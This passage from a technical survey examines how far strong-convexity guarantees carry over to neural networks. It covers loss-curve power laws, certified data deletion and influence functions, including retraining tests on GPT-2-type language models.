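The exponent is less certain than the fits suggest. Meterez and colleagues fitted their own tuned runs with a free exponent and the same lowest loss for all runs. Nearly all the exponents were close to 1, which corresponds to an excess loss proportional to 1/T. Because nobody knows the lowest loss, formulas based on 1/T and 1/√T can describe similar data. For example, if the true excess loss is 1/√T and T runs from 1 to 4 in some unit, the curve 0.333 + 0.667/T agrees with it at both ends and differs by only 0.04 at T = 2. The two shapes are easier to tell apart over an 80-fold range, which favours 1/√T for the runs of Bu and colleagues.

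Even a convergence rate of 1/T would not imply a useful μ. On a quadratic, averaging the iterates makes the error from noise fall like 1/T. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as in a well-specified linear regression, flat directions add about as much to this error as steep ones.

### Two verdicts on GPT-2

Tran and colleagues measured a negative convexity ratio for GPT-2, so its loss is not convex. Bu and colleagues nevertheless found that a bound for convex losses, with its constants chosen to fit, predicts GPT-2's loss curve with an R² of at least 0.95. These findings are compatible because the loss curve can have the shape the bound describes even when the inequality used to prove the bound does not hold.

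A convex model can fit a loss curve well even when the loss is not convex, because the curve records the loss only along one path. For example, if g(x) is convex, the loss g(x) − y² curves downward everywhere in the y direction, but gradient descent that starts at y = 0 stays there and produces the same loss curve as it would on g.

Bu and colleagues do not claim that convexity explains why the formula works, and they list the lack of an explanation among the limitations of their work. They note that their starting bound needs the convexity inequality only along the training path, between the points visited and from each of them to the minimiser. But the convexity ratio tests something close to the inequality from each point to the minimiser, and for GPT-2 this failed with the reference point that Tran and colleagues chose. Either the inequality would hold with another reference point, or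 the formula works for some other reason.

The fitted constants do not include the curvature of the loss around the minimiser. This may not matter much for choosing a learning rate, but it matters a great deal for the stability guarantees, which depend on that curvature.

### How small curvatures produce power laws

Near the end of training, a convex quadratic can be an accurate local model of the loss. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic whose curvature was the Gauss–Newton matrix, trained on it, and evaluated the resulting parameters on the real model. Starting 90% of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the decrease in the real loss to within 10% for a further 8% to 10% of the full training budget. Starting from the halfway point, it was that accurate for at most 2% of the budget. These runs used the cosine schedule. With a constant learning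 rate, the match was very poor.

The excess loss can follow a power law even though a quadratic describes training so well. Along a direction with curvature λᵢ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies that direction's share of the excess loss by the constant factor (1 − ηλᵢ)² at each step. The total need not shrink by a constant factor, because it adds up many shares that shrink at very different speeds.

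Suppose the i-th direction has curvature 1/i and initially contributes i^(−1.5) to the excess loss. With a step size of 1, the loss after t steps is

Σ i^(−1.5)(1 − 1/i)²ᵗ.

After t steps, training has almost eliminated the loss from directions with curvature far above 1/t and barely changed the loss from those with curvature far below 1/t. The remaining loss is roughly the sum of i^(−1.5) over all i above t, which is proportional to 1/√t. More generally, if the curvatures fall like i^(−p) and the initial contributions to the loss fall like i^(−q) with q > 1, the loss falls like t^(−(q − 1)/p).

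With a billion directions, this loss is strongly convex, with μ = 10⁻⁹ and κ = 10⁹:

| Steps t | Actual loss | Power law, 1.25/√t | Strongly convex bound, 2.61(1 − μ)ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 2.61 |
| 1 million | 0.0012 | 0.00125 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000018 | 0.00004 | 0.96 |
| 10 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000125 | 0.00012 |

For the first million steps, the strongly convex bound hardly moves while the actual loss falls by a factor of about 2,000. The faster decline that strong convexity guarantees begins only after hundreds of millions of steps. This illustrates Francis Bach's objection to tiny values of μ. Over the first million steps, the loss closely follows a 1/√t curve, which gives no sign that μ is positive.

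Real loss curves may not arise this way. Meterez and colleagues estimated both exponents for their language model at the end of training. In the part of the tail they could resolve, p was about 1 and q was 0.1 to 0.2 for the Gauss–Newton matrix. For the full Hessian, q was between 0.3 and 0.6. The usual explanation of power laws requires q above 1, because otherwise the flattest directions account for most of the excess loss. If q were 0.15 throughout the spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would account for about 2% of the excess loss.

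With such a small q, the part of the loss that depends on the starting point would fall exponentially rather than as a power law, and only after a time of order dᵖ, where d is the number of parameters. Meterez and colleagues therefore attribute their 1/T curves to gradient noise. Their measurement removes the main empirical support for applying the simple model above to the end of training. It does not establish what happens earlier, when the steep directions still contribute loss that training later removes.

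The spectrum makes a useful μ unlikely for both the full loss and its Gauss–Newton quadratic. The full Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so the loss is not strongly convex. The Gauss–Newton quadratic is convex, but if its curvatures fell like i^(−0.96) across all 168 million of the model's parameters, κ would be about 80 million. The whole training run took about 46,000 steps at a batch size of 64. Over that many steps, the reduction in excess loss guaranteed by the factor (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ is less than 0.1%.

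## Tests of guarantees carried over to neural networks: data deletion and influence estimates

When a loss is strongly convex, its inverse Hessian can be used to estimate how removing a training example moves the minimiser. Certified data deletion uses this estimate to remove an example's effect from a trained model without retraining, and influence functions use it to estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. The proofs for both methods fail when the strong convexity constant μ is zero. Newer deletion methods cover neural networks, but they either save little computation over retraining or offer only a loose or conditional guarantee. Influence functions often find relevant training examples for a network, but the usual version does not estimate the effect of retraining without them.

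### Deletion by one Newton step

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but a model trained on that data may still contain traces of it. Retraining without the data removes these traces but takes a lot of computation. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) replace retraining with a single step for linear models with weight decay of strength λ.

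Let θ̂ minimise the penalised loss summed over all n examples, and let F be the same sum without the deleted example. Write g for the deleted example's gradient at θ̂, including its share of the penalty. All n gradients cancel at θ̂, so ∇F(θ̂) = −g. With H for the Hessian of F at θ̂, Newton's method moves to

θ⁻ = θ̂ + H⁻¹g.

If F were quadratic, θ⁻ would be exactly the retrained minimiser. For other losses some gradient remains at θ⁻, and the proof bounds it. F adds up n − 1 losses that each have curvature of at least μ = λ in every direction, so no eigenvalue of H⁻¹ exceeds 1/(μ(n − 1)). This is the line of the proof that uses μ. If no example's unpenalised loss has a slope above G, then g has norm at most 2G, and the step is at most 2G/(μ(n − 1)) long, which matches the general sensitivity bound. Over that distance the Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step, where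 γ limits how fast the curvature of one example's loss can change. The leftover gradient is this change multiplied by the step, so its norm is at most

γ(n − 1) · (2G/(μ(n − 1)))² = 4γG²/(μ²(n − 1)).

A small leftover gradient can still reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each example has its own feature, so a weight is non-zero only if the matching example was in the training set, and even a weight of 0.001 reveals that it was. They therefore add a random linear term ⟨b, θ⟩ to the training loss, with b drawn from a Gaussian distribution. θ⁻ then exactly minimises the loss for a slightly different b, one shifted by the leftover gradient. A strongly convex loss has only one minimiser, so each b corresponds to one set of parameters. Noise that hides the shift in b therefore also hides the deletion.

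The guarantee is called (ε, δ)-certified removal, where ε is a privacy budget and not an accuracy. For every set of possible models, the probability that deletion produces one of them is at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus δ, and the same holds with the two exchanged. The noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = (bound on the leftover gradient) · √(2 log(1.5/δ))/ε.

For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, G = 1 and γ = ¼. With n − 1 = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the worst-case bounds are:

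| μ | Length of the Newton step | Leftover gradient | Noise σ | Typical shift from noise where curvature is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.000044 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.044 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 100 | 440 | 44 |

Each tenfold drop in μ multiplies the noise by 100 and its effect on the parameters by 1,000. At μ = 0.01, the noise can move the parameters further than the deletion does. At μ = 0.001, the bound is useless because it exceeds the norm of g, the gradient that would remain if the model were left unchanged, which is at most 2.

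Guo and colleagues also computed a bound from the data, which on handwritten digits was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound. They tested a linear classifier on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on other data. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each deletion took less than 1/250 as long as retraining.

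Deleting data with one Newton step can fail even with strong convexity if the model has many parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) analyses models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. In these models, deleting even one example with a single step requires so much noise that it damages the rest of the model. A second step greatly reduces the noise required.

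### Deletion without strong convexity

Guo and colleagues list nonconvex losses as unsupported, and much of the later theory still assumes some form of convexity. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses linear models with a uniformly convex penalty as its working example. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), its proofs should extend to a nonconvex loss if the old and new minimisers lie in the same basin and the loss is strongly convex there.

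Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Newton step but add a constant τ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is called damping. They also confine the parameters to a ball of radius R. If the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue, the distance from their result to the retrained model is at most

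2R(MR + τ)/(τ + λ_min),

provided τ is larger than every eigenvalue in magnitude. This applies to nonconvex networks, but it guarantees very little. Any two points in the ball are at most 2R apart, and the bound exceeds 2R whenever λ_min is negative. Leaving the network unchanged therefore has a better guarantee than updating it.

On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0 to 10,000 cut the bound on the distance to the retrained model from 35,078 to 43.8, but the true distance only fell from 26.5 to 26.2. Under the paper's noise formula, achieving ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 with a bound of 43.8 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 212 to every weight. Zhang and colleagues instead plot results for values such as ε = 1,000, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. They also choose the smoothness constants by hand, so the stated ε is imprecise.

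The updated network classified 87.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 88.0% for the original network and 82.7% for a retrained one. Other tests were more favourable. An attack that guesses which images were in the training set was right 78.0% of the time, slightly less often than for the retrained network. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) also uses a looser budget for a convolutional network (ε = 100 and δ = 0.1) than for logistic regression (ε = 1 and δ = 0.001).

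Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, drop the Hessian and make no assumption about the loss. They scale the trained weights down to length at most C₀, then fine-tune on the remaining data with noise, weight decay λ and gradients cut to length at most C₁. Imagine the same procedure starting from a retrained network. If D is the distance between the two runs, one step of size η changes it to at most

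(1 − ηλ)D + 2ηC₁,

because the two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁. Weight decay plays the part of μ, as in the stability proof for stochastic gradient descent. But there the second term was divided by n. Without convexity, the runs may move apart at every step, not just when they draw the example that differs. The distance that the noise has to hide can therefore be as large as 2C₁/λ, however much data there is.

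The noisy steps remove most of the network's accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning then restores it. In one CIFAR-10 run, the step size was 0.01 and the weight decay 50, so each noisy step halved the weights. Under the published update rule, the 30 noisy steps shrank the original weights by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered faster than it would have by retraining from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues infer that useful information survives, though at these settings hardly any can survive in the original weights.

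The savings shrink as the target accuracy rises. After deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters, this method reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs (passes through the data), while retraining took 18. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 epochs with this method and 30 with retraining. With a larger network whose pretrained layers stayed frozen, the method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34.

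In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) explain why such savings are hard to get. The guarantee covers every starting point, including a network with random weights. If a few noisy steps reliably left a trained network accurate, the same steps would have to make a random network almost as accurate, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. In their test, noisy fine-tuning lowered a small vision transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps did not restore it.

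They propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time, which makes each disturbance smaller. They also replace the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained networks, taken from ten pairs of training runs with matched random seeds. Strong convexity would give a proven bound on this distance, but here the guarantee holds only if the estimate is right. After one class was deleted from CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

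### The influence formula

Influence functions use the same Newton step to trace a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics. Give one training example's loss ℓ a small extra weight s, and let θ(s) be the minimiser of f + sℓ, where f is the average training loss. The gradient is zero there:

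∇f(θ(s)) + s∇ℓ(θ(s)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to s at s = 0 gives Hθ′(0) + ∇ℓ = 0, where H is now the Hessian of f, so

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ.

Removing the example means setting s = −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example then changes by about

(1/n)⟨∇ℓ_test, H⁻¹∇ℓ⟩.

The derivation requires θ(s) to be the unique minimiser and the Hessian to be invertible. Strong convexity guarantees both and keeps the eigenvalues of H⁻¹ at or below 1/μ.

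In a direction with curvature c, where ∇ℓ has component p, the formula predicts that removal moves the parameters by p/(nc). If c is tiny, the predicted movement is huge, and a linear approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. If c is zero and p is not, the formula gives no finite answer. If c is negative, the formula tracks a stationary point that is a maximum along that direction, so it predicts movement opposite to that of gradient descent. The Hessians of trained language models have many eigenvalues near zero and some negative ones.

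Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, where its assumptions hold. They trained a model on handwritten digits, chose a misclassified test image, and retrained the model after removing each of the 500 most influential training examples in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They also tested a convolutional network, using a convex quadratic approximation of the loss. But they retrained the network for 30,000 steps from its existing weights, so the test could not show whether a network trained from scratch would change in the same way.

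Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended strongly on the weight decay and the choice of test example.

Nonconvexity may not be the only reason influence estimates correlate poorly with the results of retraining. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated such tests under convexity and then examined the validation procedures. Removing one training example usually has a tiny effect, and retraining a network adds randomness, so even a correct estimate may correlate poorly with a single retrained network.

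### What the damped formula estimates

Most applications to networks replace the Hessian with Q + τI, where Q is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For the usual losses, Q has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of Q + τI is at least τ and the matrix is invertible.

Suppose training of the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² stops at a = b = 0.1. Giving the example more weight should increase both a and b, because the prediction is 0.01 and the target is 1. The Hessian's eigenvalue along (1, 1) is −0.97, so the original formula gives −0.10 for both a and b, which has the wrong sign. The Gauss–Newton eigenvalue in the same direction is 0.02, so the damped formula with τ = 0.1 gives +0.83, which has the right sign. But the size of the estimate depends mostly on τ, since it is +3.3 for τ = 0.01 and +0.10 for τ = 1.

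Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified the question to which the damped formula is the answer. Start from the trained parameters θₛ, whether or not they minimise anything, and minimise

(average change in the training predictions) + s · ℓ(θ) + (τ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term measures the change with a Bregman divergence, which is how far a convex function lies above its tangent. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The labels cancel, so at s = 0 the minimiser is θₛ itself, even if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues use the term "proximal Bregman response function" for the movement of the minimiser as s changes.

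If the network is replaced by its linear approximation around θₛ, the first term becomes a quadratic with Hessian Q. The whole objective is then strongly convex with constant at least τ, so the classical derivation applies and gives exactly −(Q + τI)⁻¹∇ℓ. The damped formula thus estimates how the network would change if one example's weight changed while the network's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values, a restriction that retraining does not impose.

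Later work has largely accepted that influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues (2023) interpret their estimates for language models this way in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining. Agreement with that response shows that the linear approximation is accurate, but not that deleting the data would have the predicted effect.

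### Retraining tests on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. For a given grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one GPT-2-type model with the sentences that contained it and one without them. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, those sentences were its likely source, and a good influence estimate should rank them highly. They trained the models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and scored samples of about five million sentences.

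On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The proportion that did varied with the task, the model's size and the approximation of the Hessian. The original formula is meant to predict how much the loss would change. Sindlinger and colleagues scale each adjusted gradient to length 1, so their scores can only rank examples, and the test does not check that prediction.

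Other results are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, a standard keyword search retrieved such documents better than influence scores did. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) gives more support to influence estimates. For 15 grammatical phenomena, removing influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. But in preliminary small-scale experiments for *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), influence scores in several domains correlated negatively with the measured usefulness of the data.

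Many retraining tests compare only rankings. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a common test of this kind, the linear datamodelling score. The researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on 100 random halves of a dataset, add up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual losses. Multiplying every estimate by ten would not change the score. Estimates that score well are useful for choosing data, but a high score doesn't show that the inverse-Hessian formula correctly estimates the size of a loss change.

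### What each repair proves

| Repair | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton step for deletion | the trained network | with negative curvature, the distance bound is no better than for an unchanged network |
| Damped Gauss–Newton influence | a linearised substitute objective | the effect of retraining |
| Noisy fine-tuning | the trained network after heavy noise | any guarantee of accuracy |
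| Training only the last layer | the last layer, with the original proof | anything the earlier layers learned from the deleted data |

Guo and colleagues compare the updated model with one retrained without the deleted data. For noisy fine-tuning, the retrained network also goes through the same noisy steps before the comparison, so a method could pass by damaging both networks equally.

Guo and colleagues' proof applies to a neural network only when training is limited to the last layer, because that layer is a linear model once the features are frozen. The guarantee extends to the whole network if the earlier layers were trained without any data that someone may ask to delete.

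If the earlier layers were trained on data that may need to be deleted, Guo and colleagues train them with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training to limit the effect of any single example. The total budget is then the sum of the budgets for the earlier layers and the last layer. They tested this on photographs of house numbers, with a total budget of about ε = 0.1 for ten deletions. A network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7% accuracy, while one that combined privately trained earlier layers with a linear last layer reached 71.2%.
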